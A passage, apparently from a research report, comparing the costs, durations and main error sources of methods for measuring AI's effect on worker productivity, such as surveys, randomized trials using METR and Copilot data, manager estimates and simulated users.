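The table compares payments to participants, where the studies give enough information to estimate them. It leaves out researchers' salaries, which could easily be the larger expense.

| Method | Money | Time | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of workers | About $49,000 for METR's 349 respondents | Three months | Mistaken beliefs, and who replies |
| Trial with people's own tasks | About $74,000 for 246 tasks in METR's first trial | Five months | Refusals and withheld tasks |
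| Trial with a fixed task | At most $15,200 for 95 people in the Copilot trial | A few hours per person | A task unlike people's real work |
| Trial that assigns people | Nearly five times as many people as METR's second trial, in the example above | Weeks or months | Refusals, and differences between people |
| Asking managers | Little beyond their working time | Less than an hour each | Unknown accuracy, and an interest in the answer |
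| Paying people to give up AI | About $2,900 per person per month, in the example above | At least a month | Mistaken beliefs about the benefit |
| Simulated users | Under 33 cents per conversation | Minutes per conversation | No real work to improve |

The survey figure assumes that METR paid 70% of respondents an average of $200, and the figure for its first trial assumes two hours per task at $150 an hour. If tasks in the second trial also took about two hours, 800 of them would have cost around $80,000 at $50 an hour, compared with $240,000 at the first trial's rate. Halving the width of the confidence intervals would take about four times as many tasks, and the result would still leave out the tasks that developers held back.

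A survey can be expensive if it is long and its participants are well paid. A firm that asks its own staff a few questions will spend much less, but the answers will be no more accurate. A fixed-task trial costs relatively little and measures results, so it may be the best choice for a firm that does many similar short tasks, such as answering customers' questions. For long and varied projects, a firm will probably learn more by randomly assigning its employees' own tasks to be done with or without AI, and paying employees enough that few refuse.

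Trials with people's own tasks may also become more expensive as AI improves. If a developer is paid $50 an hour, a task that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it costs $100 to test with AI and $1,000 without. The tasks on which AI helps most are therefore the most expensive to measure, and they are also the ones developers are least willing to do without AI.
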